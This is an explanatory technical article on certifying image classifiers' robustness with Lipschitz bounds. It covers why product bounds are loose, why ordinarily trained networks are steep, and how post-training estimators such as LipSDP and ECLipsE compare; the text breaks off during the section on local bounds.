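# Why certifying neural network robustness with a Lipschitz bound requires controlling that bound during training

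## What does a Lipschitz certificate prove, and how is it computed?

A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that a classifier, usually a neural network for images, will give the same prediction for a particular input if that input changes by less than a certain distance. The distance depends on how far the top class's score is above the runner-up's on that input. It also depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes.

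Researchers want such guarantees because trained networks are fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice, called adversarial perturbations, can make a deep image classifier give a wrong answer. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that these perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. A good score on ordinary test images is therefore little evidence that none exist. Testing against known attacks gives stronger evidence, but a better attack may still find one, and better attacks have broken many published defences.

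The size of a change to an image is usually measured by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. The certified radius of an input is a length in this sense, and "certificate" can mean either the radius or the proof behind it.

Robustness and provable robustness are separate properties, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool and yet offer no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes), so a proof is always available, but the proven distances are tiny if the inputs lie close to the boundary. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. If the network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate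 guarantees that it will classify every nearby image as a dog too.

### From a score to a radius

A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is that highest score minus the next highest. Write F(x) for the whole list of scores on input x. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of F if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

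where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the global Lipschitz constant. If the inequality only has to hold for pairs of inputs in some small region, such as a ball around one image, the smallest L that works there is a local constant. A certificate does not need the smallest value. Any upper bound on it will do, at the price of a shorter radius.

With two classes the network can make do with a single score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of f. To flip the prediction, a perturbation has to bring the score to zero, which means changing it by |f(x)|. The score changes by at most K per unit of distance. So the perturbation must have a length of at least |f(x)|/K, and every input closer than that keeps its class:

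radius = |f(x)| / K

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) use the same fact to certify that the prediction at x is safe at radius ε whenever |f(x)| > εK.

More classes bring in a factor of √2. Now L limits the movement of the whole list of scores, so a perturbation of length r can move that list by at most Lr. The prediction is in danger when the winner falls and a rival rises. If each of the two could move by the full Lr, the margin could shrink by 2Lr, but they have to share one budget. Should the winner fall by a and the rival rise by b, then a² + b² can be no more than (Lr)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, at Lr/√2 each, and it then comes to √2·Lr. Moving any third score only uses up budget. And since every other class starts at least as far behind as the runner-up, the runner-up's gap covers them all. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018),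 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give the full proof of the result:

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Suppose the top two scores are 7 and 4, so the margin is 3, and L = 2. The radius is 3/(2 × √2), or about 1.06. A perturbation of that length can move the score vector by a Euclidean distance of at most 2.12. In the worst case, the top score falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5, which leaves both at 5.5. Any shorter perturbation leaves the original top score higher than the second.

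The two formulas are consistent, because the difference between two scores can be treated as a single score with a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L. The factor of √2 depends on how length is measured. In Brau and colleagues' general theorem, it becomes 2 if one measures a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel and the resulting change in the scores by the largest change to any score.

The argument only compares x with inputs inside the radius, so a local Lipschitz constant is enough. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) states that a radius ε is safe if ε times the local constant over the ball of radius ε is less than the margin divided by √2. Because the local constant depends on ε, the user has to search for the largest ε that passes. A local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. But it is different for every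 input, and as Leino and colleagues note, it has to be recomputed for each one, with memory use that grows with the number of inputs processed together.

### Multiplying the layers

All of this assumes that L is known, but computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard for all but very small networks. An upper bound takes little computation if we treat the network as a chain of layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first such bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

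Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound for the whole network, because each layer acts on the previous layer's outputs. Suppose the first layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the second can at most triple it. Two images that start 1 apart are then at most 2 apart after the first layer and at most 6 apart after the second. The true constant may be lower than 6, since the two layers may not stretch the same pair the most. For ordinarily trained networks, the product is usually far too large to be useful.

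The remaining step is to find the Lipschitz constant of each layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. Since b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, the layer's constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖, and W always stretches some vector by exactly that factor. A convolution, the standard operation of image networks, slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the image. It is also linear, so its constant is the spectral norm of the large matrix that describes its effect on the whole image. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the spectral norm of the kernel, reshaped into a matrix, can underestimate this constant by a factor of up to √n, where n is the largest number of kernel positions that cover any one input value.

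Between the linear layers sit activation functions. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two numbers are never further apart after this step than before it, so ReLU has constant 1 and drops out of the product. For a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), lists Lipschitz constants of 1 for the hyperbolic tangent, ¼ for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Each GELU layer therefore increases the bound by about 13%. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus theirs. Dot-product attention, the core of transformer models, has no finite global constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so the product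 bound does not apply to a standard transformer.

Computing a spectral norm exactly takes a lot of computation for a large layer, so the usual substitute is power iteration. This method starts with a random vector u and repeatedly scales it to length 1, multiplies it by W, and multiplies the result by the transpose of W. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of the matching singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. When u is scaled to length 1, the length of Wu then approaches ‖W‖.

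For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 2, and a starting vector halfway between the axes, the estimates are 2.55, 2.86, 2.97 and so on, approaching 3 from below. Stopping too early therefore gives an estimate that is slightly too small, and a certificate that relies on it is not strictly valid.

Tsuzuku and colleagues noticed that the step with the transpose gives half the gradient of ‖Wu‖² with respect to u. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so their procedure doesn't need an explicit matrix and works for any linear operation, including a convolution together with the normalisation layer after it. Weights change only slightly from one training step to the next, so one round per step is enough to keep the estimate current. They estimate that this adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch.

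Tsuzuku and colleagues also tightened the certificate, and they used the tighter version in their experiments. The factor √2 allows for the worst pair of classes, but in most networks the last layer has a separate row of weights for each class, so the bound can be computed for each pair. The gap between the scores of classes i and j can change no faster than the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers times ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, the distance between the two rows. This rate is never more than √2 times the full product bound, so the certified radius is never smaller than before.

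The weights are fixed after training, so the Lipschitz bound needs to be computed only once. Each certificate then requires a division and one forward pass, the same pass that produces the prediction. This speed is the method's main attraction. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input and radius is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size, and the approximate alternatives can be slow.

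Leino and colleagues timed several certification methods on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Certifying their own network with a global product bound took 0.4 seconds. BCP, which uses local Lipschitz bounds, took 5.8 seconds. The method of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which uses a simpler convex shape to enclose all the outputs a perturbation could produce, took about 42 minutes, though on a different graphics card. Randomised smoothing, which takes the majority class over many noisy copies of each image and gives a guarantee only with high probability, took more than ten hours.

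Szegedy and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found them large. They noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that any exist. They suggested penalising large bounds during training to reduce the network's errors on new data, not to certify individual predictions. Later work used the Lipschitz constant together with the margin for certification.

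### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

Each certified radius applies to only one input, so researchers compare whole networks by fixing a radius in advance and reporting certified accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are certified at that radius. Papers abbreviate it as VRA (verified-robust accuracy) or CRA (certified robust accuracy). It is a lower bound on the share of test inputs where the network is both correct and robust at that radius.

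Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on the same share. It is measured by running an attack and counting the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that make the correct answer less likely and moves it back into the permitted ball whenever it leaves. When the attack succeeds, it has found a counterexample, so no sound certificate can cover that input.

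A few radii are standard, for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10, and either 0.3 or 1.58 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The values 36/255 and 1.58 come from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which set them so that the Euclidean ball has approximately the same volume as the box of images in which each pixel may change by up to 2/255 (CIFAR-10) or 0.1 (MNIST). These are modest distances. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. A perturbation of length 1.58 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit changes each by nearly 6% of the brightness range, which is easier to see.

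On CIFAR-10, the network of Leino and colleagues classified 77.0% of the unaltered test images correctly. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, it still classified 69.2% correctly under a PGD attack, and it certified 58.4%. The true share of images on which it is both correct and robust lies between the last two figures. For the 10.8% of images that withstood the attack but were not certified, we have neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample. A tighter bound or a stronger attack could settle some of them.

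The upper figure is reliable only if the attack used to compute it is strong. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with a heavy version of PGD on several networks. On one MNIST classifier produced by adversarial training (training on attacked images), the robust accuracies measured with the two attacks differed by more than 22%.

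## Why does the certificate fail on an ordinarily trained network?

Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers on the training images. It has no term for robustness and does not limit the Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues trained four image classifiers this way, as a baseline for their own method, and tried to certify them with the product bound. Certified accuracy was 0.0% for all four.

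The certified radius is a margin divided by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a very large bound gives a very small radius. The bound is itself a product of two quantities:

product bound = looseness × true Lipschitz constant

Looseness is the factor by which the bound exceeds the true constant. If the certificate fails because the bound is loose, the network may well be robust, but the calculation is too crude to prove it. The true constant measures steepness, the fastest rate at which the scores change anywhere. When a network is steep close to an image, a small perturbation may change the prediction. If it does, no valid certificate can cover that image at that radius, however good the calculation. A better calculation can remove looseness, but removing steepness requires a different network.

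Leino and colleagues cite two papers from 2018 that raised these problems. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues reported that an upper bound on the global constant could not certify any useful radius. That result alone does not show whether the bound was loose or the networks were steep. Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised the narrower worry that a layer-by-layer bound may be too loose even when the true constant is small enough. Separating the two causes also requires a lower bound that approaches the true constant.

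### Measuring looseness and steepness separately

For any pair of inputs, the change in the network's output divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues searched for the pair with the largest ratio. For each of 100 random pairs of test images, they moved both images over 7,500 gradient steps to increase the ratio. They kept the largest value across all the pairs.

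They then ran a local version of the search, in which both inputs had to stay within the certification radius of one test image. They averaged the largest ratios found around 100 test images. The results for three of the standard networks appear below. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Standard network | Radius | Product bound | Largest ratio found anywhere | Mean of the largest ratios found near test images |
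|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |

The true global constant of the CIFAR-10 network lies between 1,100 and 12 million, so the upper bound is at most about 11,000 times the true constant. The corresponding limits are about 390 times for the MNIST network and 61,000 times for the Tiny-ImageNet network. The actual ratios may be smaller, because the search may have missed steeper pairs. Leino and colleagues point out that the search gets harder as the number of pixels grows, so part of the apparent looseness on larger images may come from a weak search.

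Unlike the 12 million, the 1,100 comes from the network's outputs on two actual inputs, so no valid global Lipschitz bound for this network can be lower.

To see what these constants mean for a certificate, we can turn them into margins. Leino and colleagues ran their searches on the margin itself, the difference between the predicted class's score and another score. For a constant of this kind the factor √2 drops out, and an image qualifies for a certificate when its margin exceeds the radius times the constant. (They use the same definition in the tighter version of their certificate, so the product bound presumably refers to the margin too. If it referred to single scores, the first figure below would double.) For the CIFAR-10 network at radius 36/255, this gives:

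- with the product bound, a required margin of about 1.7 million;
- with 1,100 as the exact global constant, about 155;
- with 96.2 as the exact local constant, about 14.

Real margins are far smaller than the first figure. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network has a margin of 10.2. That network is not the one in the table, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale. For a margin of 10, the product bound is about 170,000 times too large. Even with all the looseness removed, the constant would still be at least 15 times too large. Looseness therefore accounts for most of the shortfall on the network in the table, but steepness alone would be enough to make a certificate based on the global constant fail.

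The figures 1,100 and 96.2 differ because they measure the network's actual steepness in different places, not because of looseness. The global search can reach inputs that look nothing like photographs, and its figure is the steepest slope it finds anywhere. The local search stays close to real images, where the CIFAR-10 network is about eleven times less steep. A local certificate would benefit from this, but the average required margin of 14 is still more than 10. That average is also calculated from a lower bound, so the true requirement can only be higher.

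The other two networks follow the same pattern with different proportions. The MNIST network needs margins of about 85,000, 220 and 27 at its much larger radius. The Tiny-ImageNet network needs about 3.1 million, 51 and 6. The figure of 6 suggests that a good local bound could certify some Tiny-ImageNet images.

Attacks test a network without using any Lipschitz constant, so they provide an independent check. Leino and colleagues ran a PGD attack on all four standard networks.

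| Standard network | Radius | Correct, no attack | Correct under PGD attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (smaller network) | 0.3 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST (larger network) | 1.58 | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the PGD attack changed the prediction on only 2.3% of the test images. PGD can overestimate robustness, so a stronger attack might change more. But unless PGD missed nearly all the vulnerable images, the network is robust at this radius on most of the test set, and the product bound can't prove it for any image.

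On CIFAR-10, the certificate fails mostly because the network itself is not robust. The network classified 85.7% of the images correctly, but for well over half of those, the attack found a perturbation of size at most 36/255 that caused a misclassification. Even a perfect certification method could therefore certify at most 31.9% of the test set, and a stronger attack could lower that limit. The larger MNIST network is also not robust for many images at radius 1.58, where the attack succeeded on more than half of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded on nearly half of the images the network had classified correctly.

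The two MNIST rows also show that "robust" means little without a radius. A radius of 1.58 is more than five times 0.3, and a standard digit classifier that holds up well at the shorter distance can be easy to fool at the longer one. (The two networks also differ in size, so the radius may not explain the whole difference.)

### Why the product bound is loose

The product of the layer constants is exact only if some pair of inputs is stretched as much as possible at every layer. This rarely happens in practice, for several reasons.

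The simplest is that different layers stretch different directions. Take a network of two linear layers, each acting on a pair of numbers:

W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10)

Suppose a network takes two numbers as input and has two linear layers. The first layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second number by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer's matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But together the layers multiply each number by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is 100 times too large because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even though the two stretches apply to different numbers.

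Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove a general result behind this example. If a chain of square matrices, with no activation functions, leaves every input unchanged, its product bound equals the true value of 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. This is because the earlier matrices together must undo the last one, so in the direction that it shrinks the most, they must stretch by the inverse of that amount. The product bound is therefore at least the last matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In the example, this ratio is 10/0.1, or 100, which equals the product bound.

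The activation functions add looseness of their own. ReLU counts as 1 in the product, but a ReLU neuron passes on no change at all while its input is negative. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme case with one neuron in each of two layers:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The product bound is 1000 × 1000, or a million. But y is never negative, so the input to the second ReLU is never positive, which makes z always zero and the true Lipschitz constant 0.

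This is hard to correct for in general. In another of their examples, a neuron with an output weight of a million responds to an earlier neuron only while the earlier value lies between two thresholds. The network is extremely steep in that interval if the earlier value can enter it, but otherwise the large weight has no effect. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what values the earlier layers can produce, which cannot be determined from the spectral norms of the weights.

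Biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds to its outputs, have a similar effect, but the product bound ignores them. This is harmless for a single linear layer and the activation after it, where Kuang and colleagues show that the bound is exact for almost all square weight matrices. It becomes a problem when a second linear layer combines the results, because the biases determine where each neuron switches on.

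They demonstrate this with a network that takes one number x and feeds it to an even number of ReLU neurons, each with weight 1. The output layer adds half of the neurons and subtracts the other half. With 100 neurons, each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √100 = 10, so the product bound is 100. Now consider two choices of bias:

- If all the biases are equal, the added and subtracted neurons cancel exactly. The output never changes, and the true constant is 0.
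- If the subtracted neurons have bias 1 and the added ones have bias −1, the subtracted neurons switch on first. Between x = −1 and x = 1 they act alone, and the output falls with slope 50.

The weights are identical in both networks, and so is the bound. Its looseness is 2 in one and infinite in the other.

The certificate can also fail because the bound depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling does not change the function the network computes. If the input to a ReLU becomes ten times larger, so does its output. One can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output, but this can change the spectral norms of the two layers. Suppose that both layers start as diag(1, 1), with a ReLU between them, so the bound is 1. Rescaling the first neuron turns them into diag(0.1, 1) and diag(10,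 1), which raises the bound to 10 for the same function. A larger factor can make the bound as large as one likes, and Kuang and colleagues note that this holds for any ReLU network.

They also measured how much of a real bound comes from scaling. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST to 97% test accuracy, and its product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling of the neurons, with the function unchanged, lowered the bound to 21.94 in about half a minute. ECLipsE, a far more elaborate estimator, took nearly five minutes to reach 17.88, so rescaling alone gave more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

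A bound of 26.78 also shows that ordinary training does not always produce an enormous product. The MNIST network of Leino and colleagues has a bound of 54,000. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since Kuang and colleagues describe their images only as normalised, while Leino and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1. But depth also has a large effect on a product, and the network of Kuang and colleagues has three weight layers while that of Leino and colleagues has seven. The average factor per layer in the three-layer network is about 3.0, and seven layers with that average would already give a bound of more than 2,000.

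Looseness compounds in the same way. The standard CIFAR-10 network has eight weight layers, so a product bound of 12 million means an average factor of 7.7 per layer. The steepest pair of inputs that Leino and colleagues found corresponds to an average of only 2.4. An overestimate of about 3.2 times per layer multiplies to about 11,000 over eight layers. For other networks, Kuang and colleagues cite published results in which the product bound was too large by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

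### Why the network itself is steep

Brau and colleagues illustrate steepness with ResNet-56, a standard image classifier with 56 layers. They plotted how the margin changes as one CIFAR-10 image is moved in the direction that reduces the margin fastest and in a random direction perpendicular to it. The margin is 10.2 at the original image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

The margin therefore drops by an average of roughly 146 per unit of distance. Any valid Lipschitz constant for the margin around this image must be at least that large, so the certified radius for this image cannot exceed 0.07, half the standard radius of 36/255.

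Brau and colleagues also plotted a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers, whose margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance. Its certified radius on the same image is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's margin is thirty times larger, yet it falls to zero within less than a third of that distance. The researchers picked this single image as an illustration, but the attack results above suggest that it is not unusual. Attacks within a distance of 36/255 changed the predictions of Leino and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network on most of the images it had classified correctly.

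Part of the explanation lies in the usual training loss, cross-entropy. When only one rival class matters, the loss on an image is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the correct class's score minus the rival's. It keeps falling as m grows. At a gap of 3 the loss is about 0.05, at 6 it is about 0.0025, and at 10.2 it is about 0.00004. Training can therefore lower the loss simply by making the scores larger once the predictions are right. The easiest way to do this is to scale up the weights of the last layer.

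Scaling up the weights makes the Lipschitz constant larger but does not by itself make the certificate worse. If every score doubles, the margins and the constant both double, so the certified radius, which is their ratio, stays the same. The constant is a problem only when it is large compared with the margins. The CIFAR-10 network could not reach its required margin of 155 by scaling up its scores, because the required margin would rise by the same factor.

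What does harm the certificate is that cross-entropy depends only on the scores at the training images. How quickly those scores change nearby makes no difference to it. Imagine inputs that are single numbers, with one training example at 0 and another, from a different class, at 1. Two networks each compute one score, positive for the first class and negative for the second:

- Network A's score falls in a straight line from 10 at x = 0 to −10 at x = 1. Its slope is 20, and the decision boundary is at 0.5.
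- Network B's score falls from 10 to −10 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, and stays at −10 from there on. Its slope is 200, and the boundary is at 0.05.

Both networks give the same scores on the two training examples, so they have the same loss, about 0.00005 per example. But at x = 0, network A is safe against any perturbation shorter than 0.5, while network B is safe only against those shorter than 0.05. The loss does not favour A, so whether training produces A or B depends on other things, such as the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Standard networks often resemble B near real images. The loss does not prevent this, but it does not explain why it happens so often.

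For network B at x = 0, a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not improve the certificate. The constant is exactly 200, and the certified radius of 10/200 = 0.05 is poor even though it exactly equals the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that in real networks, too, a better estimate does not by itself give large certificates, because training has to push the boundary away from the images first.

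At x = 1, the same network's certificate fails for a different reason. The score there is −10, so the certified radius is again 10/200 = 0.05, although the boundary is 0.95 away. The global constant of 200 is exact, but it describes the steep stretch at the other end of the line, while the score near x = 1 is completely flat. Because the certificate uses the same global constant for every input, one steep region shortens the certified radius everywhere, even far from that region.

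## Can a better bound computed after training rescue it?

After training, the weights are fixed and only the calculation of the bound can improve. Researchers have found tighter bounds on the global Lipschitz constant, as well as local bounds that hold only near a given image. Both can considerably increase the certified radius, but that radius can never exceed the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which the fixed weights determine.

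### Computing the constant exactly

For a fixed pattern of active neurons, a ReLU network multiplies its input by a single matrix and adds a fixed vector. The spectral norm of that matrix is the network's steepness on inputs with that pattern. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over all patterns that some input can produce.

A network with 200 hidden neurons has up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to check, and it is hard even to tell which ones can occur. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works on every network.

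Exact methods are still possible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), for example, use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers (here, these encode whether each neuron is on or off). Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods, all with running times that grow exponentially.

Virmaux and Scaman also proposed SeqLip, a faster approximation that uses a greedy search. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the greedy search may return a number below the true constant, which could make a certificate invalid. SeqLip is also slow. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) ran it on random networks with 40 neurons per layer, and it gave no result within ten minutes on a network with only five layers.

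### A tighter bound from the slope of the activation

The only fact about ReLU that the product bound uses is that its output never changes by more than its input. But ReLU's output also never falls when its input rises, so the change in output divided by the change in input always lies between 0 and 1. This property is called slope restriction, and the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent have it too.

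A small network shows what this adds. It has one input x, two ReLU neurons and one score:

score = ReLU(3x + p) − ReLU(2x + q)

The first weight matrix has spectral norm √13 and the second has √2, so the product bound is about 5.1. Let the input change by d, and let the outputs of the two neurons change by a and b, so the score changes by a − b. Slope restriction prevents a and b from having opposite signs, so the largest possible change in the score is 3d, reached when a = 3d and b = 0. If opposite signs were possible, a = 3d and b = −2d would change the score by 5d.

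LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, finds such proofs automatically. It writes slope restriction as one inequality per neuron, here a(3d − a) ≥ 0 and b(2d − b) ≥ 0. It then multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number and adds them up, choosing the multipliers that prove the smallest Lipschitz bound. In this example the multipliers 2 and 3 work:

9d² − (a − b)² = 2a(3d − a) + 3b(2d − b) + (3d − a − b)² + b²

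None of the four terms on the right can be negative, so (a − b)² is at most 9d², and 3 is a valid Lipschitz constant.

For a large network, the same calculation has a variable for every input value and every hidden neuron. Finding the best multipliers means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must keep a quadratic expression from ever being negative. Standard solvers can find its global optimum. LipSDP can use one multiplier per neuron or one per layer. Using one per layer is faster but gives a looser bound.

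Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with a multiplier for every pair of neurons and reported that its bounds almost matched a lower limit on the true constant. That result is unreliable because the version assumes that if the inputs of two neurons change by the same amount, their outputs do too, which is false when one neuron is on and the other is off. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) cite a later counterexample and use only the other two versions.

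The valid versions ignore the biases, which can make their bounds loose. In the small network above, the biases are p and q. If both are zero, the score equals x for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the true constant is 1. If q is low enough that the second neuron switches on after the first, the score rises with slope 3 between those two points, so the true constant is 3. LipSDP gives 3 in both cases.

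The effect can be much larger. In the 100-neuron example of the previous section, LipSDP gives a bound of 50, half the product bound, for both choices of bias. The true constant is 50 for one choice and 0 for the other. Kuang and colleagues note that this kind of looseness can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Splitting the problem by layer

LipSDP's main practical limit is network size. Its running time is polynomial, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) describes scaling it to very large networks as an open problem. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) makes it faster on deep networks, with no loss of accuracy, by replacing its single large constraint with an equivalent collection of smaller ones.

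ECLipsE goes further and solves one small problem per layer. It passes a matrix from each layer to the next, which limits how much the distance between two inputs can have grown in each direction. The product bound passes only a single number, which sets the same limit for every direction.

In the earlier example of two layers, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), now with a ReLU between them, the product bound is 100. ECLipsE gives the true constant, 1, because its matrix shows that the first layer enlarges only the first number, which the second layer then shrinks.

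A quicker variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, so it needs no optimisation. In the same example it gives a bound of about 71. Most of the looseness remains because the same multiplier applies to both numbers.

Splitting the constraint by layer is exact, but ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers using only the layers so far and the next one, so its final bound can be looser than LipSDP's. Its running time grows linearly with depth. Its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), because it keeps only a fixed number of matrices at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of up to several thousand times over earlier methods.

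Later improvements have been modest. Syed and Hu derived several alternatives to ECLipsE-Fast's formula and took the best result for each network. This lowered the bound by 8% on a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer (from 18.79 to 17.32), by 9% on a random network with 100 layers (from 74.57 to 67.64), and by between 3% and 5% on three wider MNIST networks.

The MNIST example of Kuang and colleagues in the previous section gives the clearest picture of what the extra computation buys. For a given margin, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so their results can be turned into relative radii:

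| Method | Bound | Time | Certified radius relative to the product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported | 1.00 |
| Product bound after rescaling neurons | 21.94 | 31 seconds | 1.22 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds | 1.50 |

Nearly five minutes of computation increases each certified radius by 50%, and a tenth of that time increases it by 22%. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives the same bound however the neurons are scaled, so poor scaling does not loosen it. Kuang and colleagues report that the gap between the rescaled product bound and ECLipsE almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

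A 50% gain would be useful if the certified radius were already nearly large enough, but for the previous section's standard CIFAR-10 network, the product bound was about 170,000 times too large for a margin of 10. The product bound is looser for deeper networks, so the gain could be much larger than 50%, but it can't exceed the looseness itself, which is at most a factor of about 11,000 for the CIFAR-10 network.

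The CIFAR-10 network may also be too big for these methods. The largest networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested in 2025 had 70 layers of 120 neurons and only five inputs. Standard LipSDP ran past the one-hour limit on them, so they had to cut the networks into ten-layer pieces and multiply the bounds of the pieces, which brings back some of the looseness of a product. For comparison, one convolution with 32 output channels produces 32,768 values from a CIFAR-10 image, and a full matrix of that width has more than a billion entries.

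### Rescaling the scores or shrinking the weights

Rescaling a trained network to reduce its Lipschitz constant doesn't change its certified radii. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by the product bound makes any network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, but it also shrinks the margins by the same factor.

Rescaling the CIFAR-10 network to be 1-Lipschitz would reduce the margin required at radius 36/255 to 0.14, but it would also reduce a margin of 10 to 0.0000008. Being 1-Lipschitz is therefore evidence of robustness only if the margins are large on the same scale.

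Shrinking the weights of the earlier layers doesn't help either. If all the biases shrink to match, the result is the same as dividing the scores. If they don't, the decision boundary moves. For example, a classifier that uses the sign of a single score, 10x − 5, has its boundary at x = 0.5. Dividing only the weight by 10 gives x − 5, which moves the boundary to x = 5 and changes the class of every input between 0.5 and 5.

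One could instead reduce only the largest singular values, since they determine the spectral norm, but this also changes predictions. Suppose the last layer is diag(10, 1) and its input is (0.2, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the network predicts the first class. Reducing the larger singular value to 1 changes the scores to 0.2 and 1, so the network predicts the second class. The network would need more training to recover its accuracy, so the bound would no longer be obtained purely after training.

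### Bounds near a single image

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a certificate from a local bound. One first chooses a ball of radius ε around the image and finds an upper limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere in the ball. The certified radius is then

radius = min(ε, margin / local bound)

The certified radius can't exceed ε, the radius of the ball, because the local bound holds only inside the ball. A small ball gives a small local bound but also a small certified radius. Enlarging the ball raises that limit but may bring in regions where the network is much steeper, which would increase the bound.

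Hein and Andriushchenko derived the local bound for networks with one hidden layer. Fast-Lip, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, extends the idea to deeper networks. It first calculates a range for the input of every neuron, valid for all images in the ball. If the range is entirely negative, the neuron is off throughout the ball and passes on no change. If the range is entirely positive, the neuron is on throughout and acts as a linear function. The bound has to allow for a neuron being on or off only if its range includes zero.

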